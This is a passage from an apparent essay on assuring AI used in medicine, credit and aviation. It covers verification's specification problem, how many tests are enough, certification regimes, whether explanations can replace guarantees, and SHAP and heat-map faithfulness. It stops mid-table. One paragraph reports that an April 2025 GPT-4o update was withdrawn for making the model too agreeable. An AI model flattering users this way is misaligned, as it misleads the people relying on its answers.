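A second problem, which faster verifiers would not solve, is defining what the network should recognise. To prove that a network recognises tumours, someone would have to define *R* as the set of all scans that show a tumour. But a scan is stored as a grid of numbers, and nobody has a formula that picks out the grids that show a tumour. *CAMUS* (2019) makes the same point about self-driving cars. A verifier cannot check that a car detects every pedestrian without some way to determine which images contain pedestrians and where.

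This is because people use machine learning for tasks they can't write rules for. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) argues that specifying the inputs properly is no easier than programming a solution to the original problem. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) adds that with such a definition "we probably would not need a neural network anymore".

Researchers therefore usually prove a narrower property. They take a scan *x*₀ that a radiologist has labelled and let *R* be the set of all scans in which every pixel is within a small distance *ε* of its value in *x*₀. They then prove that the network gives every scan in *R* the same label as *x*₀. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls this "data as specification" and finds that nearly all existing work relies on it, although it covers only a tiny region around each example.

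This kind of stability is useful because a hospital would want to know if invisible scanner noise could change a label from "tumour" to "no tumour". But a proof about one patient's scan does not carry over to the next patient's, and a stable label can still be wrong. For example, a network that labelled every scan "no tumour" would be perfectly stable. Work on even this limited type of guarantee has only recently begun in medical imaging, according to *CalCErt* (2026).

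Some researchers get closer to the intended property by using another program to supply the missing definition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a second network to recognise stop signs, then checks whether the driving network brakes whenever the second network detects one. *CAMUS* uses a simulator, in which the position of each pedestrian is already known. The proof covers only the signs that the second network recognises or the scenes that the simulator can produce, so somebody still has to test the second network or the simulator by ordinary means.

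Verification can also be applied to a model's reasoning rather than its perception. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) checks whether the diagnosis in a model-written radiology report follows logically from the findings in the same report, using medical rules that clinicians have reviewed. This caught clinically important errors that comparisons of wording had missed. However, if the model reports a shadow on the lung that isn't in the image and correctly infers pneumonia from it, the report will pass.

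The specification problem is less severe for credit, where the inputs are named quantities. A bank could specify that lowering an applicant's debt-to-income ratio, with everything else unchanged, must never reduce the score. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists such comparisons between two runs of a network among the things that, until recently, the standard specification language could not handle without special tools. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version of the language can express properties involving several uses of the same network. When it was first tried on a set of 50 ACAS Xu problems about this kind of consistency, the tools found counterexamples to all of them. A proof that the bank's model has this property would rule out one kind of arbitrary refusal. It would not show that the score predicts repayment, and Aisha's bank would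 still have refused her because of the wrong figure in her file.

### How much testing is enough

When nobody can state the property formally, people can still count errors. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and a hospital tests it on *n* independent cases like those it will meet in use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the hospital sees no failures in *n* tests, it can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

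Three hundred tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 per cent. To show that a system fails less than once in a million cases, the hospital would need about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test failed. If a sepsis model made no serious errors in a fresh test on 42,000 hospital stays, the number the Duke team used to develop theirs, this would show only that such errors happen less than once in 14,000 stays. Sepsis models make mistakes much more often than that, so the rule matters most for rare and disastrous failures, such as a tenfold overdose.

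The calculation also depends on two assumptions that hospitals often can't meet. The first is that the tests are independent, but a thousand scans from one machine might all share a fault that scans from another machine would reveal. The second is that the test cases resemble later ones. If only 30 of the 300 clean tests involved children, the limit for children is about 10 per cent, and if none did, the tests provide no limit for them.

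### What certification adds

Testing alone cannot show that an airliner is safe enough. Aviation authorities expect a failure that could destroy the aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Authorities therefore also examine how the manufacturer built the system. Under DO-178C, the standard they accept for aircraft software, developers write down what the software must do and trace each requirement to the code and tests. For the most critical functions, someone other than the author must check much of this work.

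Certified software can still fail if its specification is wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX had a certified software function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if one sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people. The software had met its requirements. The American regulator had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, which weakened the independent check. But regulators had the power to ground the aircraft, and they did so worldwide within days of the second crash. It stayed out of service in the United States until late 2020.

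DO-178C does not fit neural networks well because no requirement corresponds to any particular parameter. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a three-month consultation on proposed specifications for AI in aviation, which would also carry over the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal is meant to connect the specifications to existing aviation rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that this proposal was planned for 2026.

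Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, quotes EASA on the main requirements. An organisation would have to define a system's operating conditions and show that its training and test data represent them. It would also have to measure performance in service, look for deviations and keep records for investigators. A certified system could not keep learning in operation, so the organisation would train any new version separately and introduce it through a controlled change. At first, EASA would also limit how critical the system's function could be. These limits make the evidence more useful because the system in use is the one the authority assessed, and its worst failure is less serious.

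Explanations have a supporting role in this scheme. EASA told Halldale that explainability should help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. It is required alongside verified performance and robustness, so presumably neither could replace the other. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is close to the Explanation View. It considers black boxes unsuitable for safety-critical uses and wants AI to meet the same certification standards as other equipment. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for more independent systems, meaning those that work jointly with people or act unless a person overrides them.

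### Medical devices and the AI Act

Medical-device review usually requires less. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For software that reads scans, the main evidence is often its accuracy on stored images. Only the highest-risk devices go through premarket approval, which normally involves clinical trials. The FDA can order corrections or a recall if problems appear later.

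The FDA does not generally require a device to explain each output, but an adequate explanation may exempt software from device regulation if it lets clinicians review the software independently. The clinician's check then replaces the regulator's, which makes sense if the clinician has the time and knowledge to do it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, where a clinician would find it particularly hard to retrace how the software reached its answer.

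The AI Act's conformity assessment covers a provider's risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and arrangements for human oversight. For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including credit and hiring, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies. An AI medical device is usually assessed by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products against both the AI Act and device law. A patient therefore gets an outside check that a loan applicant does not, although the loan applicant has the clearer right to an explanation under Article 86. Providers of credit systems do not have to complete the self-assessment until December 2027.

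Both regimes also rely on evidence gathered after approval. The AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use and report serious incidents, and authorities can order a system off the market. Testing before sale can't provide this protection, and products outside the regime lack it.

### Critical uses without a certificate

The United States has no equivalent of device review for tools used in criminal sentencing. In 2013, a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after seeing his risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose method was a trade secret. He appealed, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep considering such scores as long as they did not treat them as decisive. Judges also had to be warned in writing that the method was secret and that nobody had completed a study validating the tool on Wisconsin's population.

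Clinical software can also reach patients without regulatory review. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis alarm that the FDA had not cleared, made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the alarm on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Epic's own figures had been considerably better. The study was retrospective and covered only one medical centre, and Epic disputed its conclusions. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figures had no independent finding to compare them with. The FDA first authorised an AI tool for sepsis in 2024.

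General-purpose chatbots are harder to regulate as medical devices, because whether software counts as one depends largely on its maker's stated purpose. Clinicians use them for medical purposes anyway. Blease and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, surveyed about 1,000 British general practitioners. One in five said they used generative AI tools in their practice, most often ChatGPT, and more than a quarter of those users had asked for possible diagnoses. The respondents were not a random sample, so the true proportion may differ. Weissman and colleagues (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Decision Support Output*, found that two popular models readily gave advice that would normally require FDA authorisation, which neither model had.

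The AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, but these mainly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, large-scale risks. None of them amounts to certifying that a model's medical advice is accurate. All three kinds of assurance are weak for this use because nobody can write down the property to prove, the range of possible questions is too wide for a test set to represent well, and no authority has assessed the product for giving medical advice.

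Evidence about one version of an AI system also may not apply to the next. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI said the new version had done well in the company's tests and in small trials with users. A clinic that had validated the previous version would have had no evidence about the new one and might not have noticed the change.

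Device law deals better with changes made after approval. A manufacturer must apply to the FDA again before making a significant change, unless the agency has already approved a plan that describes the change and how the manufacturer will test it. The AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider planned at the first assessment. These plans let manufacturers correct faults and retrain models without waiting for another review. However, an update may reach patients when an authority has approved the test method but hasn't seen the results.

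## The argument that explanation can stand in for a missing guarantee

A doctor whose only available program is uncertified can still ask for its reasons. Suppose the program recommends a blood thinner for a 78-year-old woman and lists her irregular heartbeat and her age. Both are standard reasons for giving the drug because they raise the risk of a stroke. But the doctor knows that the woman had a bleeding ulcer last week, which makes a blood thinner dangerous. The ulcer is not on the list, so the doctor withholds the drug. This check worked without any proof or certification of the program, and people who demand explanations from unproven systems often hope for checks of this kind.

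### The premises

The argument behind this hope has five premises:

1. Relying on a system in a critical decision requires good grounds for thinking that its output is right.
2. No proof or certificate supplies those grounds for this system.
3. An explanation reveals the grounds on which the system produced its output.
4. A competent person can judge whether those grounds are good.
5. That person's judgement catches enough of the wrong outputs to make it reasonable to rely on the rest.

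The conclusion is that a competent person who has the explanation may use the system without a guarantee. This goes beyond the Explanation View, which does not include the claim that explanations are enough.

Few people would dispute that trust needs good grounds. The premise about proofs and certificates is true of many systems, including the chatbots that some British general practitioners consult, but it leaves out validation. A hospital can test a program that no authority has certified. If the results are good enough, they provide grounds for trust without an explanation. Defenders of the Validation View would reject the argument at this point, so it matters most for systems whose test results are limited, secret or nonexistent.

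The remaining premises depend on evidence. An explanation reveals the system's grounds only if it is faithful, and research on post-hoc methods directly examines whether explanations are. Whether a competent person can judge the grounds depends partly on the subject. Doctors could compare Swartout's rule about calcium with known pharmacology, but no textbook lists the pixels that should count as evidence of a tumour. Experiments in which people review AI advice with and without explanations provide evidence on whether they catch enough errors.

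### Defects that explanations exposed

The best support for the argument comes from cases where explanations revealed faults that accuracy scores did not. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a program that recognised horses in photographs about as well as a deep neural network did. Heat maps showed that in many pictures the program relied on a line of text naming the photograph's source, which appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers added this text to a picture of a car, the program classified the car as a horse. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags, so relying on them raised the accuracy score.

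*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) describes a medical version of this problem. Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, often taking the images of infected and uninfected patients from different sources. Networks trained this way scored almost perfectly on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. Heat maps and computer-altered X-rays suggested that the networks were using features outside the lungs, such as the letters radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. These markings vary between hospitals, so a network could do well by recognising where an image came from.

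In the COVID-19 case, an accuracy test on images from elsewhere also revealed the fault. The explanations added a likely cause, and a developer without a second hospital's images might have noticed the problem from the heat maps alone. Explanations can also help people predict where a system will fail. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gives the example of an image classifier that used spoons to identify chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows this can expect the classifier to report sauce in pictures that show only a spoon, and to miss sauce that has no spoon beside it.

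The researchers who found these faults could compare many images and run experiments. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that grouped the heat maps for a whole collection, so that an odd strategy would show up as a cluster. A doctor or loan officer usually sees one explanation at a time and has to decide whether one output is right.

A bad reason is weaker evidence that an output is wrong than it seems. A user who saw the source tag light up on a photograph of a horse would be correct to think that the program had a bad reason, but rejecting the answer would have been a mistake because the photograph did show a horse. Similarly, a network that recognised a hospital's lettering would usually give the right diagnosis at the hospitals that supplied its training images. These discoveries are a strong argument for developers and auditors to use explanations, but they give much less support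 to the idea that a user can use them to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

### How many errors a reviewer must catch

For a yes-or-no decision, simple arithmetic shows what "enough" means in the last premise. The figures here are invented for illustration. Let *p* be the fraction of outputs that are right. A reviewer reads the explanation of every output, overrides a fraction *d* of the wrong ones and also overrides a fraction *f* of the right ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a right output always spoils it. The final accuracy is

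*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

Without the reviewer it would be *p*. Review therefore helps only if (1 − *p*)*d* is larger than *pf*, or equivalently if *d*/*f* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*). This means more than half of the outputs that the reviewer overrides must be wrong.

Suppose the system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer corrects 50 of the 100 errors. If she also overrides 5 per cent of the correct outputs, she adds 45 errors, and accuracy rises only from 90 to 90.5 per cent. If she overrides 10 per cent of the correct outputs, she adds 90 errors and accuracy falls to 86 per cent.

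| Accuracy of the system alone | *d*/*f* must exceed | Accuracy after review, *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05 | Accuracy after review, *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 81.5% | 78% |
| 90% | 9 | 90.5% | 86% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.6% | 89.6% |

A reviewer who is a great help with a poor system can do real damage with a very good one. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its errors will still add more errors than they remove by overriding more than about one in 200 of its right outputs.

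Even without an explanation, a doctor who sees the output and the patient's chart will catch some errors, so the value of an explanation is only the difference it makes. With a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, an explanation that raised *d* from 0.5 to 0.6 would add one percentage point to the final accuracy. If it also made the doctor slightly more suspicious of right outputs, so that *f* rose by 0.02, that would subtract 1.8 points. An explanation that made wrong outputs sound convincing would reduce *d*.

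In practice the conditions can be easier or harder than this. In critical decisions, one kind of error is often much worse than another. If missing a tumour is 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary biopsy, a reviewer could check only the scans the system labels "no tumour". Even if 99 per cent of those labels are right, she needs a ratio of only about 5. She may also be able to order another test instead of reversing the answer herself. The conditions are harder when there are ten possible diagnoses, because a reviewer who correctly rejects the system's answer may still pick a wrong one.

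The calculation reveals a problem with the whole argument, because the reviewer can't tell from an explanation what *p*, *d* and *f* are. Somebody has to measure them by comparing outputs and overrides with the right answers, which is a form of validation. Without evidence about any of these numbers, a hospital doesn't know whether its doctors improve the system's decisions or make them worse.

### Answers that a user can check

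*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2024) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the user verify the answer. Suppose a program identifies the left-hand exit as the way out of a maze and draws the path to it. Checking whether the path crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze, and a person who does so will catch nearly every wrong path and reject hardly any right ones. A list of the factors that counted most in a loan decision does not allow this kind of check, because the applicant might fail to repay even if every factor on the list is accurate and relevant.

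Fok and Weld say this is why people given AI advice and explanations so often do no better in experiments than the AI alone. They add that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. Nothing available in an emergency department can confirm a prediction that a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours.

In the blood thinner example, the doctor could not verify that the drug would have harmed the woman, but she could compare the list of reasons with the chart and see that something important was missing. Aisha, whose bank had the wrong figure for her debts, could have checked a stated ratio of 45 per cent against her own payments. In both cases the explanation helps because it contains something the person can check.

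If Fok and Weld are right, it does not matter whether an explanation is faithful to how the system reached its answer, because the user is checking the answer itself. The path through the maze would be just as useful if a second program had drawn it and the first had reached its answer in some other way. This suggests that the best substitute for a guarantee about a system is often evidence about the particular case, and that this evidence need not describe the system.

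Checking takes time as well as knowledge. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) model explanation as a search for something both parties already understand that the explainer can connect to the new idea. In the simplest version, the explainer has *N* concepts, including the one that needs explaining, and the listener shares *K* of them without the explainer knowing which. The explainer tries them one at a time, and the expected number of attempts is *N*/(*K* + 1). With 100 concepts, this is 20 attempts if 4 are shared and 5 if 19 are shared.

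Each failure also gives both sides reason to think they have less in common than they had hoped, so they can rationally give up before finding a connection that exists. Truong and colleagues describe an engineer who has to explain a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to a doctor. The engineer might begin with the mathematics, when comparing the model to asking several colleagues for a second opinion would have worked. Although both are honest and able, the consultation may end before they understand each other.

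They reverse the original argument, concluding that where explanation fails, people who want to use the system have to trust it, so trust replaces the explanation that was meant to support it. They consider trust a poor substitute, because someone who accepts an answer on trust can't adapt it or pass it on with understanding. They also worry that people will trust language models because of explanations that sound good but are spurious, and may then ask for fewer. Their purely theoretical model leaves out much of what happens in a real consultation, but it shows why competence alone may not be enough to judge a system's grounds.

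### An exemption for software that clinicians can review

The American exemption for clinical software that professionals can review comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. A program qualifies if it meets all of four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or published guidelines.
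- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The last criterion has much in common with the five premises. In both, a competent person sees the grounds, judges them and takes responsibility for the result, and the developer does not have to satisfy a regulator first. One law firm's summary, Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, says companies are probably outside device regulation if a clinician can evaluate the software's reasoning and the other conditions hold, but should expect oversight if the software obscures its logic.

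The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria, including what it means by the "basis" of a recommendation. The FDA issued this guidance, which is not legally binding, on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It says developers should identify the intended users and patients, and the information the program needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and what results they obtained in clinical studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out anything unknown, such as missing data.

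Much of this is test evidence, not explanation. The FDA wants clinicians to have the study results so they can judge how well the program is likely to work on their own patients, including groups nobody has tested it on. The exemption therefore does not let an explanation replace validation.

One of the agency's examples is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure by matching a patient's records to clinical guidelines. It shows how the patient meets the guidelines' criteria and which expected information was missing. The program can qualify for the exemption, and a clinician could repeat the matching by hand, which makes the recommendation verifiable in Fok and Weld's sense.

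Another program suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published a summary of its performance, but the FDA still classes it as a device. Clinicians can't see which parts of the patient's record it uses or which variables influence its suggestions. They also can't tell whether the developers kept the training and test data separate, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity. The developers would have to correct all of this, so a list of influential variables would not be enough.

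The exemption's limits also match weak points in the argument. It covers only advice to professionals, and the FDA treats software that gives such advice to patients or their carers as a device. It also excludes urgent decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts may be exempt, but the FDA would regulate one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. The agency gives automation bias as a reason, since people under time pressure are more likely to follow a wrong suggestion or miss something the software did not mention.

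The FDA gives a sepsis alarm as one example of a device, so a tool like Duke's would fall under device regulation even if it showed nurses the reasons for every red card.

The 2026 text is somewhat more lenient than the 2022 version it replaced. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* notes that developers now need to describe their methods only in enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. The law firm Covington reports that the FDA will also tolerate software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate, whereas the earlier version required a list of options. Covington does not see a fundamental change of policy, and complains that the guidance doesn't address AI. That complaint is slightly unfair, because the FDA includes AI techniques among the methods that a developer might have to summarise. But the guidance doesn't explain how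 a developer could make the basis of a deep learning model's advice reviewable.

The criteria also don't cover how well the reviewer performs. A program qualifies if its maker intends it to enable independent review and provides suitable information. The FDA says that some developers may need to test usability, but developers don't have to show that clinicians who read the information catch wrong recommendations. A hospital that installs an exempt program may have evidence about *p* in the calculation but is unlikely to have any about *d* or *f*.

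### Testing instead of explaining

Shen rejects the whole argument and thinks trust can come from testing a system rather than explaining it. Many institutions disagree, and Shen cites NIST, the American standards institute, as saying that explainability is necessary to determine whether a system is trustworthy. Shen's reply builds on the idea of trust under a contract, which Jacovi and Miller also use. A contract is something the system is trusted to do, such as diagnosing the patients of a particular hospital with a certain accuracy. Shen argues that anyone who can run the system on whatever cases they like can measure whether it meets the contract without seeing inside it, so interpretability is not necessary for trust. Doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and people with a new pacemaker often check their pulse by hand at first, then stop once they have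 found the device reliable.

Shen also argues that interpretability is not sufficient, except for very simple systems. A programmer who has read every line of a complicated program still has to run it. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Similarly, a drug needs a clinical trial even when there is a convincing theory of why it should work. Shen would score each piece of evidence out of five for how well it supports its conclusion and how relevant that conclusion is to the intended use. A mathematical proof might get 5 for the first and only 1 or 2 for the second, whereas a test on new cases might get 4 for both.

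This objection is persuasive for systems that people can test, but the argument from explanation is mainly about systems they can't. To measure a system's accuracy, people must be able to run it on cases that resemble future ones and have known answers. Eric Loomis could not run COMPAS on other defendants, and a general practitioner can ask a chatbot anything but may not know which of its answers are right. Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort, and says that people who have no suitable cases, or can't state precisely what they want from the system, must infer its behaviour from indirect evidence. Explanations are one source of such evidence, and Shen expects them to be useful when data are scarce. The objection therefore shows that an explanation should not excuse anyone from a test they could have run, but not that explanations are worthless when no such test is possible.

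### Trust in the doctor who checks

A different objection starts from the account of trust in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022), which treats trust as reliance without monitoring. A doctor who trusts a program in this sense accepts its results without checking each one, and she is justified if she has good reason to believe the program is reliable. An explanation would contribute to her trust only if it gave her that reason and so let her check less.

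Ferrario and Loi think that it does neither. Explaining an output does not measure how reliable the program is, and a doctor who reads explanations to catch errors is doing more checking. They acknowledge that developers use explanations to find and correct faults, as with the source tags, but call this contribution indirect. Once the developers have corrected the program, its users should rely on tests of the corrected version, regardless of how the fault was found. Ferrario and Loi also say it would be a mistake to consider an explainable model with little testing more reliable than a black box that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases.

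They do think explanations can support someone else's trust. A patient relies on a doctor who uses the program, and the two together can be more reliable than the program alone. In their example, a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a patient's skin lesion is cancer. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. He then looks at a heat map and finds that the pixels with the most influence on the system's output are far from the lesion. He concludes that the system has probably made a mistake and follows his own judgement. The patient has more reason to trust him because he did not trust the system completely.

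This dermatologist can benefit from a less reliable heat map than a reviewer who questions every output. Suppose the system is right in 90 per cent of cases, he is right in 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 260 times, and the system will be right in 180 of those cases and he in 80. If he consults the heat map only when they disagree, he will improve on the system's accuracy if he overrules its wrong outputs at more than 2.25 times (180/80) the rate at which he overrules its right ones. For the reviewer who questions every output, that ratio has to exceed 9. A heat map that led the dermatologist to overrule the system in half of the 80 cases and a tenth of the 180 would correct 40 outputs and spoil 18. The pair would be right 92.2 per cent of the time, better than either alone.

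These numbers are invented, and much depends on whether heat maps separate the 80 cases from the 180 that well. The example is also one-sided. A heat map that highlights healthy skin is a reason for doubt, although, as with the horses, the answer may still be right. A heat map that highlights the lesion gives the dermatologist very little information, because a wrong answer could depend on the lesion too.

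Ferrario and Loi don't claim to have shown that explanations have this effect, and they call for studies that measure the accuracy of doctors and systems working together. In the meantime, they suggest that patients could treat explainability as a rough indication that the pair is reliable. They argue that a company can test a program on thousands of stored images, but data on how well a particular doctor works with it are harder to collect, and hospitals are unlikely to publish figures that would embarrass their staff. This is a fair description of what patients can find out, but an indication is useful only if it usually goes with what it indicates. Until someone has done those studies, a patient can't know whether explanations make the pair more reliable or only make the doctor more confident.

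### Explanation as part of certification

Explanations could also become part of the evidence for a guarantee, which would spare the individual user some of this work. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) propose that authorities certify systems on both performance and explainability. They compare an explanation to a structural inspection, which can reveal a crack in a bridge that has carried every load so far. An explanation could similarly reveal that a model depends on a coincidence in its data, even if it has passed every test. They hope that a model that relies on the right physical mechanisms will also cope better with untested conditions.

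Under their scheme, examiners would compare a model's explanations with established knowledge, such as conservation laws. They would then vary the conditions, including to extremes, and check whether the explanations stayed stable, because a sudden change might reveal a weakness before the accuracy figures did. They would also treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. The results would give investigators a record to consult after a failure.

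Vinuesa and colleagues admit that a perfect model would need none of this, but they consider perfection utopian. They also warn that some explanations create a false sense of understanding, so examiners would have to test the explanations as well as the model. Their article is a proposal, and they report no trial in which examiners using explanations made better decisions than those using test results alone.

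The proposal avoids several weaknesses of the original argument. Specialists would examine the explanations before anyone relied on the system, and they would have time to compare many cases, as the researchers who found the source tags did. Performance tests would continue, so explanations would not have to replace them. But the scheme depends on having a firm standard to check the explanations against. In fluid mechanics, the field from which the article takes its main examples, an examiner could reject a model whose explanation implied that air had appeared from nowhere, because that would violate conservation of mass. A bank examiner has no comparable law for deciding how much 14 months in a job should count towards a mortgage.

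## Whether an explanation shows what the system did

The argument that an explanation can stand in for a missing guarantee depends on the explanation accurately describing what the system did. But a post-hoc method can give a plausible account of something the system never did, and the reader usually can't tell.

### How feature attribution works

A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the most widely used methods for data in tables. It relies on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

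In SHAP, the features are the participants. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in a set *S* keep the applicant's values and all the others take values from a comparison group, the *baseline*. Adding feature *j* to the set changes this average by *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*). The Shapley value of *j* is the average of that change over every order in which one could add the features:

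*Φⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, |*S*| is the number in *S*, and the sum runs over every set *S* that does not include *j*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. With two features there are two orders, so each change has a weight of one half.

Suppose a bank's model gives a risk score based on two facts about an applicant, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 25 or more.

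| | Long time in job | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|
| **Low debts** | 10 | 30 |
| **High debts** | 20 | 60 |

An applicant with high debts and a short time in her job scores 60. The bank first compares her with an approved applicant who has low debts and a long time in the job, and who scores 10. Adding her debts first raises the score from 10 to 20, and adding them second raises it from 30 to 60. Her debts get the average of these two increases, which is 20 points. Her time in the job adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it gets 30. The two values add up to 50, the difference between the two applicants' scores.

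Now the bank compares her with all its applicants. Half of them have high debts, four in five have been in their job only a short time, and the two are unrelated. Their average score is 39. If only their debts were changed to match hers, the average would be 52, and if only their time in the job were changed, it would be 45. Her debts therefore get ½[(52 − 39) + (60 − 45)] = 14 points, and her time in the job gets ½[(45 − 39) + (60 − 52)] = 7.

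| Baseline | Baseline score | High debts | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approved applicant | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| All applicants | 39 | 14 | 7 |

The main reason for her score has changed from her job to her debts, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both calculations are correct. One explains why she scored worse than someone the bank approved, and the other why she scored worse than average. For American notices of refusal, the commentary on Regulation B accepts comparisons both with applicants who just passed and with all applicants.

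If she paid off her debts, her score would fall by 30 points, more than either attribution suggests, and the bank would still refuse her. She cannot learn this from either result.

### Heat maps of networks that had learned nothing

For images, an attribution is usually a heat map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether common heat maps depended on the network they were supposed to explain. They replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing the network had learned was left. A faithful heat map should change a great deal as the parameters are replaced.

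Gradually randomizing the network's parameters altered maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. It also altered maps from a method called Grad-CAM. But maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every parameter was random.

In another test, the researchers trained the same type of network on images whose labels they had shuffled. The network could only memorise the labels, so it got more than 95 per cent of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each picture. As a medical parallel, Adebayo and colleagues say that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

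The problem was hard to catch by looking at the maps. A method called integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the positive and negative values were no longer related to the original ones. Some heat maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model. The dermatologist overruled an AI system because its heat map highlighted healthy skin. If one of the methods that failed produced that map, the highlighted pixels might have reflected the photograph and not the basis for the system's output.

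*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the task, so they are not a final verdict on any method. In its experiments with pictures containing several objects, and networks trained to classify by only one of them, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct heat map is. Passing a randomisation test therefore shows only that a map depends on the network in some way, which is a much weaker property than faithfulness. The researchers who found the source tags on horse pictures had better evidence, because they also added a tag themselves and saw the answer change.

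### When an explanation is informative

A perfectly faithful explanation can be useless if it tells an applicant only what they already knew, such as "The model refused you because its output was 'refuse'." Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) therefore ask, in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, whether an explanation of one case narrows down what the model could be.

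They start with the set of all models that the recipient considers possible. Once she has seen the prediction for her case, she can discard every model that would have predicted something else. The explanation lets her discard those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the models that remain are, as a group, less flexible than before. The measure of flexibility is Rademacher complexity, which is how well the models in a set can fit random labels. In symbols, the condition is

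*R*(models with the same prediction and explanation) < *R*(models with the same prediction)

Whether the gradient at a person's data point tells her how the model behaves depends on what she already knew about the model. If she knew it was linear, its gradient and output at that one point determine it completely. But if the line might have tiny, steep ripples, the gradient describes a ripple and doesn't tell her the line's overall direction. The proof for more general functions is similar. One can bend almost any differentiable function in a tiny region around her data to give it the required gradient there, without changing its values on other people's data.

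| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
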